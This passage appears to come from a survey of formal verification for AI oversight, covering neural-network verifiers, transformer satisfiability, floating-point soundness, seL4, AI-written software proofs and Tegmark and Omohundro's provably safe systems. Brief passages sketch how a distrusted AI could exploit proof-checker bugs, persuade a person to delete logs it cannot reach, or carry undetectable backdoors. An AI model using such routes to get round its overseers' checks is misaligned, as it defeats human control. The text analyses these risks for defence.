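Branch-and-bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too loose to prove the requirement, it splits the problem in two and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved the requirement on every part, found an input that breaks it, or run out of time. Without a time limit, the method is complete for ReLU networks, because once every unit's state is fixed, the problem is linear and a solver can settle it exactly.

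*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques on graphics processors. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier adjusts to get the tightest bound it can. The β stands for a multiplier that the verifier uses to take each split into account. If some quantity s is at least 0 in one of the cases, then the output f is at least f − βs throughout that case, for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on f − βs is therefore also a lower bound on f, and the verifier chooses β to make it as high as possible.

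α,β-CROWN also adds "cutting planes", which are extra inequalities that can link several units. In the example, the inequality saying that the first term is no greater than the second would give the correct upper bound of 0 without any split.

### Results in 2026

The competition ran 13 verifiers on hardware of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, and each question had a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. Almost a third of the questions concern a tiny sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the others.

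These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
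| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu networks are no longer hard to verify. Three verifiers settled all 186 questions about them within the 116-second limit for each, including the one about strong turns that Reluplex had run out of time on. Splitting was important. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true requirements.

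A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but far more questions remained unsettled for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on how much of the input may vary, which in the VGG16 questions ranges from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The form of the network matters too. One benchmark uses a program called ReluSplitter to rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

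The percentages don't show how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary inputs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed three of the image benchmarks and left out questions that a basic method could settle. Other benchmarks are artificial, such as 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles whose answers are known in advance. α,β-CROWN settled all of these, which again shows that NP-complete problems can have many manageable cases.

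Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stayed correct if every color value changed by up to 2/255 of the full scale. For changes of up to 8/255, a network with the same design had 57.2% accuracy, with proofs for 35.5% of the images. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 questions remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

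The competition checks each refutation by running the network on the proposed counterexample, but it has no comparable check for proofs and accepts them unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 requirements for the vision transformers, far more than any other verifier. This claim is hard to test because the benchmark's designers had removed most requirements for which they could find a counterexample. On other benchmarks, the judges penalized ten of ACT's answers.

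The issue is more pressing for Vibecheck, which came second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track without a penalty, so it evidently works well, but anyone who relies on its proofs has to trust code written largely by an AI. The organizers hope eventually to require a checkable certificate with every proof. People could then trust a small, separate checker instead of the verifier, as in Sun's proposal for Linux.

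### Transformers and language models

Language models use the transformer architecture, in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text use information from other positions. Transformers are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks, partly because attention multiplies together values that each depend on the input, and because inputs can vary in length.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformer encoders, which read a text and give a verdict but don't write anything. They ask whether any text makes a given encoder output 1. An overseer who wants to prove that an encoder never accepts a forbidden text faces the same kind of question. The answer depends on the assumptions:

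- If texts can be arbitrarily long and the arithmetic is precise enough, the problem is undecidable. This remains true even if the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.
- If texts have a maximum length n, the problem is decidable. It is NP-complete when one measures the cost relative to n itself. It is NEXPTIME-complete when one measures the cost relative to the number of digits in n, because a text can be exponentially longer than the number that states its limit.
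- If every number in the encoder has a fixed number of bits, the problem is decidable even for texts of unlimited length. But it can be NEXPTIME-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

The undecidability proof uses a tiling problem, in which the tiles in a growing triangle must match their neighbors. Such a tiling can record a program's run step by step, like the table in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. A text can list the tiles, and an encoder can use attention to check that they match. Some text then passes the check exactly when a suitable tiling exists, and no algorithm can decide in general whether one does.

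*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) later showed that the problem is undecidable even for simpler transformers with two attention layers, including those that use softmax, the standard way to turn attention scores into weights. The case of a single softmax layer is still open. For state space models, an alternative to transformers, *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the problem is undecidable in general but decidable under two restrictions that occur in practice.

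Determining whether a transformer accepts any text is hard even at fixed precision. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for a simplified form of attention that selects exactly one position. EXPSPACE-complete problems are believed to require doubly exponential time. The problem is this hard because a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count up to 2^(2^N). The shortest text it accepts can therefore be extremely long, and a search through shorter texts would find nothing.

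Such a text wouldn't fit into the context window of any real model, so an overseer could ignore it. The problem is still computationally hard with a limited length and finite arithmetic. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that for transformers with two attention layers, proving that a particular output never occurs is co-NP-complete. This means that a violation has a short certificate, but there may be no short proof of safety.

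As Sälzer and colleagues point out, such results don't exclude incomplete methods, and the verifiers in the competition prove many facts about transformers by such means. But the transformers are tiny. The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team also replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make them easier to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only two papers on verifying transformers and describes general methods that always reach a verdict as unexplored. (Proofs based on an understanding of a transformer's internal mechanism are a separate approach.)

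The main track of the 2026 competition contained no model that writes text. The closest benchmark uses sentence classifiers for two tasks, recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and recognizing certain medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers produced variations of the sentence, such as misspellings and paraphrases, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The classifier must give the right answer everywhere in the box.

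α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. A refutation may not matter in practice, because the offending point might not correspond to any sentence. A proof has a similar gap. It covers every sentence that the language model places in the box, but the language model itself isn't part of the proof. It could place a new paraphrase outside the box, where the proof gives no guarantee.

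### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Single-precision numbers have 24 binary digits, so above 2²⁴ they can't represent odd whole numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example

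> 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact answer is 1, and double precision also gives 1. Single precision gives 0 because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴.

The order of operations also affects the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order in which a computer adds the numbers inside a network can depend on the processor, the software and how many inputs it handles at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different functions on different computers, and the proof may not describe any of them exactly.

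Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact function, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it actually runs. Many verifiers allow for rounding errors in their own calculations, but this makes them only theoretically sound. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic is also only theoretically sound, unless the deployed network uses exact arithmetic too. Szász and colleagues showed, using networks designed for the purpose, that none of the verifiers they tested was practically sound. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had already shown that neglecting rounding can lead to false guarantees.

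For an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so it matters mainly when the output is close to the requirement's limit. If the exact output clears the limit by more than the largest possible rounding error, the deployed network meets the requirement too. Standard estimates of this error hold whatever order the numbers are added in, but they can be so far above the actual error that few proofs leave enough margin.

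An overseer could instead control how the network runs. Interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the network's precision, rounding rules and order of operations. The overseer then needs a computer that always performs the operations in the same order, and a new proof if the hardware or software changes. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

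Rounding also affects the verifiers. Reluplex used floating-point numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee soundness. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a requirement only if a small tolerance was allowed, so two verifiers could both be counted as correct when one proved a requirement and the other "refuted" it. Under the 2026 rules, only an exact counterexample, checked with one fixed version of the software, can overturn another verifier's proof.

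### Stability is not honesty

The most common requirement in the competition is local robustness, the property that Katz and colleagues tested at five points. For images, the permitted change is often 1/255 of the scale for each color value, which is too small for people to notice. Robustness doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a network can misclassify a picture and all its close variations in the same way. Each proof also covers only one picture and its close variations.

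This leaves most possible inputs uncovered. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient testing will reveal. To rule out unwanted behavior, an overseer would need to prove a requirement that covers all inputs. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of a network on any two similar inputs, but succeeded only for small networks.

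The ACAS Xu requirements cover whole regions of inputs and are closer to what an overseer wants to know. But they concern the network's advisories, and an aircraft's safety also depends on how both aircraft move. Proving that an aircraft following the advisories avoids a collision would require combining the network with a model of flight, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. Some competition benchmarks include a simple world model. In one, a small network approximates the motion of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, and the controller must keep it stable. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions, 68 of them with proofs. These proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

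Honesty and harmlessness are harder to specify. The competition's standard format expresses requirements as relations between numbers, such as "the score for this category is higher than the others". Nobody knows how to express "this answer is honest" this way. A developer could train a second network to judge the first and then try to prove that the judge always approves.

In one benchmark, a network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the estimate must be close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved that this requirement holds in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. Each proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong about how far away the vehicle would look to a person. Similarly, a proof that a language model's outputs always pass a harm classifier would not rule out harmful outputs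 that the classifier fails to recognize.

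## Machine-checked proofs for real software

An overseer must also rely on ordinary software, including the operating system that confines an AI and the programs that an AI writes. This software is full of loops, and much of it accepts inputs of almost any length, but researchers have proved important facts about it. They did this at first through years of manual work, and in 2026 largely with AI.

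### The seL4 kernel

In 2009 researchers in Sydney finished the first machine-checked proof that a general-purpose operating-system kernel meets its specification. The kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, which handles only basic tasks, such as sharing out memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to programs outside it. This keeps it small, at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010, *seL4*).

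The proof compares the C code with an abstract specification, which describes what the kernel may do but not how. Suppose, for example, that the specification has a set of waiting programs, while the C code stores them in a list in which each entry contains the memory address of the next. One links the two with a statement such as "the list contains exactly the programs in the set", and then proves two things:

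1. The statement holds when the kernel starts.
2. If it holds before the C code takes a step, the specification allows a matching step, and the statement still holds afterwards.

By induction, the C code never does anything that the specification doesn't allow. The specification therefore overapproximates the kernel, and any safety property of the specification carries over to the code. As Lin (2026) explains in *Paper Notes*, one consequence is that the kernel can't crash. Secrecy needs a separate proof, because a specification that allows two outputs doesn't stop the code from using a secret to choose between them.

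Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that the proof covers 7,500 lines of C and is 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. People wrote all of it by hand. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years, and Lin puts the proof work specific to seL4 at about 11. At Lin's figure, the proof work for a million lines of similar code would take nearly 1,500 person-years.

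The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel were all correct. Trusting the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, left a serious gap because it could contain a bug or a backdoor, or its developers could interpret C differently from the kernel's developers. A later proof, described on microkerneldude, a blog by one of seL4's developers, closed this gap by showing that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code requires. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, adds a proof that the kernel enforces access control, so that programs can't exceed their permissions. It also explains how they designed the kernel to make verification manageable.

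Few projects could take on this much work, and the work doesn't end with the first proof. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study with 30 practitioners, confirmed that proofs demand a high level of expertise and identified less familiar obstacles, including maintaining proofs and having too little control over automated tools.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A short test program, the entry point, passes each input to the library under test. Suppose that a library does the following:

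> Read the first byte of the input as a number n. Copy the next n bytes into a space that holds 100.

A byte can be as large as 255, so some inputs make the program write past the end of the space. Such an overflow can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. A fuzzer would find this overflow almost immediately. If the library made the copy only after reading a particular sequence of eight bytes, random inputs would trigger the copy about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts. Fuzzers use feedback from the program to do better than chance, but they still miss bugs.

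The same test program can become the subject of a theorem:

> For every input x shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on x.

Proving this requires showing, among other things, that n is at most 100 whenever the program reaches the copy. If the code checks n beforehand, this follows from the check. If it doesn't, the proof can't be completed at that step, and the missing condition shows where the bug is.

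Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 entry points from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. The theorems rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, which are checks programmers add to stop the code when something is wrong.

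The proofs concern compiled programs for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple instruction set. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for the proof assistant Rocq. That is 900 times as much proof as seL4 had in 2009. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines.

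The theorems are much weaker than seL4's, because a program can exit normally and still give a wrong answer. A library for reading spreadsheets that treated every file as empty would satisfy them. But the proofs rule out memory errors for every input below the limit, and memory errors are among the bugs that attackers exploit most.

Trying to prove these theorems also uncovered hundreds of bugs, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One, according to OpenNET, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Fuzzing had missed these bugs even though the libraries had already gone through OSS-Fuzz, which is good evidence that the proofs add something to testing.

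Two smaller parts of the project proved more than the absence of crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. The other produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 mismatches turned out to be known edge cases. Since the new interpreter provably follows the description, a mismatch means that the description differs from CPython or that something outside the proof went wrong.

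### Proofs about x86 and ARM programs

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, and they use a more complicated standard library called glibc, which supplies basic functions to other programs. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces a different program, which the RISC-V proof doesn't cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have begun to work on x86.

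Optimizing code for speed can make it much harder to verify. When a program starts, glibc calls `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. A simple RISC-V version has 14 instructions, four of them branches. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor does the same job but needs a much longer proof, because its programmers optimized it for speed and it has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps.

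After about six weeks of work, Zellic and V12 published a Lean proof that covers an entire x86 program from when Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem is that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may still get stuck or crash earlier, during glibc startup, but the theorem limits what the program can output in that case.

The theorem assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, that Linux doesn't refuse certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The model also leaves out multithreaded programs, which have parts that run at the same time. The work is a research preview that covers far less software than Anthropic's project, but it shows that the method can handle the more complicated processors that people use.

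Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code had a more ambitious specification. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the system's AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, a messaging app, down to machine instructions, with a proof of more than three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) cites the accompanying paper for a figure of about 6.5 million lines and says the work took four weeks.

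The proof covers a small ARM program that uses Signal's code to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. It doesn't cover the rest of Signal's library, and it leaves out the generation of keys. Besides showing that messages stay confidential and authentic, it establishes two properties that limit the damage from a stolen key:

- **Forward secrecy:** the stolen key doesn't expose earlier messages.
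- **Post-compromise security:** the conversation can become secure again after the theft.

These results assume that the underlying cryptographic operations are secure, which nobody has proved unconditionally. They also cover only attackers with ordinary computers. For an attacker with a quantum computer, the agents proved only that the initial exchange of keys stays secret, and they did so in a symbolic model. Such models assume that nobody can break the encryption without the key, so they can miss attacks on the encryption itself.

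The DeepMind researchers also tested whether their theorems were strong enough to rule out real bugs, since a theorem that still holds for a program with a serious security bug is of little use. They put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each version violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

### How the projects avoided undecidability

Rice's theorem and Pérez-Acle's results about secrecy rule out only methods that work for every program. These projects dealt with particular programs that people had written to work. A programmer who checks a length before copying data usually has a reason, and that reason can become a step in the proof.

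The 64 MB limit and the modeled computer's finite memory make Anthropic's question decidable in principle, but there are far too many inputs to try one by one. The proofs instead use general arguments, like the algebra about squares.

A limit on input size is useful mainly because it keeps the numbers inside a program small. Suppose a program stores the length of its input, measured in bits, as a signed 32-bit number. The largest such number is 2,147,483,647, so the length overflows once the input reaches about 268 MB. If inputs are limited to 64 MB, one can prove that this overflow cannot happen. A large enough file would still cause it, so the overseer has to enforce the limit when the program runs.

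The researchers could also change the code. If a proof failed because of a bug, they could fix the bug and try again. If the code was correct but hard to prove correct, they could add a check that returned an error whenever n was greater than 100. The check would never trigger if the code was already correct, but it would make the proof easy. The seL4 team went further and designed the whole kernel with the proof in mind.

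### Writing the right specification

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) justifies using AI to write proofs by arguing that its mistakes don't matter, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI can try again. No checker can do the same for the specification, because it can't compare the specification with what people wanted.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, presents a version of zlib that an AI translated into Lean and proved correct. The theorem is that for every compression level and every x shorter than 1,024³ bytes,

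> decompress(compress(x)) = x.

This is an important property of a compression program, but the equation would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, which would not make any file smaller. The equation also covers only files that the compressor produced, so it doesn't establish what the decompressor does with a deliberately malformed file from an attacker. A proof of conformity with RFC 1950 is stronger in one respect, because it compares the program with a standard that other people wrote.

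*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a similar case. An engineer at Anthropic had Claude formalize some of the company's software, which led to 16 proposed changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not evidence that the remaining code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty shifts to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

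Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar division of labor for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. AI agents write the proofs, and people review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards and the main properties. For Signal, people had to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. That is 1/250 the length of the 6.5 million lines of proof, but still a lot to read carefully.

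A specification can also be right but cover less than users think. In October 2025, two companies announced a joint effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that lets people check cryptographically that somebody else's computer ran a program correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), which appeared after a bug came to light, describes the achievement more narrowly, as strong security properties for certain parts of the system. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified code. Cryspen replied with an essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification. An overseer who hears that a product is "formally verified" therefore needs to find out which parts the proof covers and what it establishes about them.

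### Modeling the machine

A proof about software also needs a formal description of how the code runs. One approach is to translate the source code into the proof assistant's language. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents did this for 4,071 functions of the standard Python interpreter. Before proving anything about a translation, the agents tested it against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

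The theorems are about the copies. If a copy differs from the original on an untested input, a theorem can be true of the copy but false of Python. Leip prefers to start from the compiled program, because the proof then doesn't depend on a hand-made copy or on the compiler. The processor's instructions still need a model, but the same model works for every program that uses them, so people can justify checking it more carefully.

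Any model leaves something out. Anthropic's proofs don't cover problems that involve several threads, libraries that load while the program is running, or hardware that misbehaves. (Models of physical surroundings are much harder to write than models of processors, and rounding is a further problem for neural networks.)

Gaps of this kind matter in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib written in Lean caused a buffer overflow. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The theorem was still true, because it described the program as a mathematical function and assumed the runtime worked correctly.

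### Trusting the checker

A bug in the proof checker could be worse than a bug in the runtime, because the checker might then accept a proof of a false statement. De Moura answers that Lean's users need to trust only its kernel, a small program that checks every finished proof, however complicated the tools that produced it. But even small checkers have had bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, as Rocq was then called.

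Such bugs rarely affected proofs that people wrote in good faith, since triggering one by accident usually takes an odd combination of features. An AI system that makes millions of attempts, and keeps whatever the checker accepts, is more likely to trigger one. If the overseer distrusts that system, the system may also be looking for bugs deliberately. Nobody could find the false step by reading 180 million lines of proof.

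One defense is to use several checkers. Lean has multiple independent kernels, and de Moura invites people to write more. A false proof would then have to pass all of them, which is unlikely unless they share a mistake. Extra checkers don't help with a bad specification, as Karazoupis showed when six checkers accepted a proof of the misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture.

One can also verify the checker by proving that its code follows the rules of its logic. Because of Gödel's second theorem, trust in the logic itself must still rest on a stronger logic or on experience.

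### Software around an AI and the AI itself

Proofs about ordinary software can help an overseer in two ways. The first is by checking code that an AI writes. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025) describes a prototype that does this with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The tool attaches a condition to every function call that could be dangerous, and a language model must prove each condition before its code is acceptable. In a case study about files, the model's first attempt provably avoided a common weakness in which a file name such as "../../log" leads out of the permitted folder. This is Necula's scheme with an AI as the untrusted supplier, and the overseer doesn't need to know how the AI works.

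The other use is to confine the AI. If an AI runs on seL4 without permission to write to a log, the access-control proof guarantees that the kernel won't let it delete the log, provided the hardware works correctly and somebody has set the permissions correctly. The AI could still persuade a person who has permission to delete the log to do so, and no theorem about the kernel rules that out.

Neither kind of proof is about the AI's own behavior. Suppose researchers proved that the program running a language model never crashes and computes exactly the function defined by the model's weights. This would protect the computer from malformed inputs and the model from errors in the program. But if that function answers a certain question with instructions for making a weapon, the verified program will correctly produce those instructions.

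## Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe systems

Confining an AI with verified software does not prove how the AI itself will behave. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want a powerful AI to run only if it carries a proof that it meets human requirements. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research in California. They argue that no other approach can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

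### From requirements to hardware

The plan has three steps. AI systems first discover the algorithms and knowledge that a task needs. AI then turns these into proof-carrying code, the kind of program that Necula's hosts accept. Finally, a worldwide industry standard requires powerful hardware to reject any code whose proof is missing or invalid.

People write the specification, with help from AI, while AI writes the code and the proof. The proof checker is the only part an AI may not write. *Provably safe systems* mentions a 300-line checker for the formal language Metamath. This checker can verify any ZFC proof in time proportional to the proof's length, so people can trust a proof too long for them to read.

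Finding the proof is a search problem. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so there are about a trillion candidates for a 40-bit proof. If an AI can find an intermediate goal that splits the proof into two 20-bit halves, it has only about two million candidates to search. In 2023, the best evidence that AI would become good at finding proofs was a Meta system that had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. Claude's 180 million lines of proof about existing software suggest that this part of the forecast was right.

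The hardware enforces what Tegmark and Omohundro call "provable contracts", which are formal rules that a secure device checks before it acts. For example, a graphics processor might require a proof before running a program, and a drone might require one before taking off. "Meta-contracts" control how people may change the contracts, such as by defining a voting procedure. Chips that erase their cryptographic keys when tampered with would protect the devices. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the processors that run AI and the factories that make them.

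Suppose terrorists want an AI to design a virus. Under the plan, the design program would not produce it, the processors would not run an uncertified program, and DNA synthesizers would not make the virus. The attackers would have to defeat all three barriers.

Writing the right specification remains difficult. Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants an AGI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons must impose those requirements formally, but they don't give formal versions. They suggest beginning with easier requirements, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Even a system that provably meets such a requirement can be insecure. As an example of poor security, the paper reports that the code preventing an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A proof that the missiles could launch only with the correct code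 would have been valid, but it would have given little protection against someone who guessed the code.

### Refusing what nobody has proved safe

People often object that the halting problem makes general software impossible to verify. In a discussion of a critique by Andrew Dickson, Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify general software, because engineers can design systems that they are able to prove safe. Under the plan, any system without such a proof stays switched off.

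This is a good answer to the theorems of Turing and Rice, because the plan's hardware only has to check an attached proof, not judge every program correctly. The hardware would refuse to run a program that consults its judge and then does the opposite of what the judge predicts. If it accepted only ZFC proofs, it would also refuse to run the 215-state machine, but neither refusal loses anything useful.

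The plan also avoids most of the trouble with Löb's theorem because a fixed checker examines each new version's proof as it arrives. The trouble would return if a meta-contract let an AI replace the checker with one that used a stronger theory.

In exchange, the plan gives up completeness, as the Linux verifier does, but the loss is much greater. The plan would refuse almost every powerful AI system in use today, because these are neural networks that nobody can prove safe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and expect that powerful deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, since the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. Their plan therefore depends on finding ordinary programs that can do the same work.

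They also argue that refusing unproved systems is necessary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Computers have only finitely many states, so *Provably safe systems* concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

This is correct for a completely described finite machine, and it doesn't require Gödel's theorem, because an exhaustive record of the machine's runs would be a proof. But such a record can be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find a proof does not show that the system has a flaw.

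The argument is weaker still for claims about the physical world, where the axioms describe only part of what happens. If safety doesn't follow from the axioms, harm occurs in some imaginable world that fits them, but that may not be the real world. The paper's introduction claims, more cautiously, that without a proof, malicious AGIs will very likely find vulnerabilities.

### Extracting a program from a network

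Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to learn algorithms, then replacing the networks with ordinary programs that run those algorithms. Training can improve a network through many small adjustments to its weights, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such guidance. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, an ordinary program can run it just as efficiently.

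One way to get that program is to have the AI write down what it has learned, much as a physicist can state a law of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AGI could do this for all of its knowledge, and that by then it might be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's weights and reconstruct the algorithm. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior.

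In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark adds that most of a large language model's parameters store facts. Researchers might separate these from a much smaller set of algorithms and prove things only about the algorithms. But facts affect safety too, since a verified program that looks up answers in an unexamined database could still retrieve instructions for making a weapon.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that automatically extracts programs from recurrent networks. These networks process a list one item at a time and keep a "hidden state", a set of numbers that serves as memory.

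1. MIPS looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the weights, mainly through transformations that don't change the network's output.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and works out which bits or whole numbers they represent.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce how these values change, and inserts them into a Python program.

For example, if a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. Each value is 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 or 5, so the network is probably storing those whole numbers.

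The second step can make a large difference. Without it, the program MIPS produced for adding the last five numbers in a list was full of unexplained constants, such as 483. With it, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them.

In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represented two bits: the latest digit of the answer and the carry. Let x and y be the next digits of the two numbers, and c the carry. The extracted program outputs 1 if x + y + c is odd, and sets the new carry to 1 if x + y + c is greater than 1. This is the method that children learn in school. It works because at every step

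> x + y + c = output digit + 2 × new carry,

so no part of the sum ever gets lost. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including those that the network never saw in training.

MIPS produced programs that passed all the tests for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when it had to write programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues formally verified one example, the adder, and did so by hand.

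The networks were also tiny, with hidden states of at most 81 numbers, and the benchmark included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly. So MIPS failed on about half of a set of simple problems that networks had already solved. It sometimes failed because noise put a few wrong entries into its tables, and in other cases because the network stored information as continuously varying quantities, which don't form clusters.

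Addition also has an exact definition, which gave the researchers something to prove. Nobody has a formal definition of a good translation or good medical advice. One could still try to prove that an extracted translation program never does a specific forbidden thing, but if the program has millions of unexplained constants, it might be no easier to verify than the original network.

### Compact proofs about a small transformer

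MIPS failed on some tasks, including finding the largest number seen so far. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a similar task but left the network as it was. They used their understanding of its mechanism to shorten a proof about its accuracy.

They trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points, each with one layer and a single attention mechanism. Each transformer was supposed to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of all lists.

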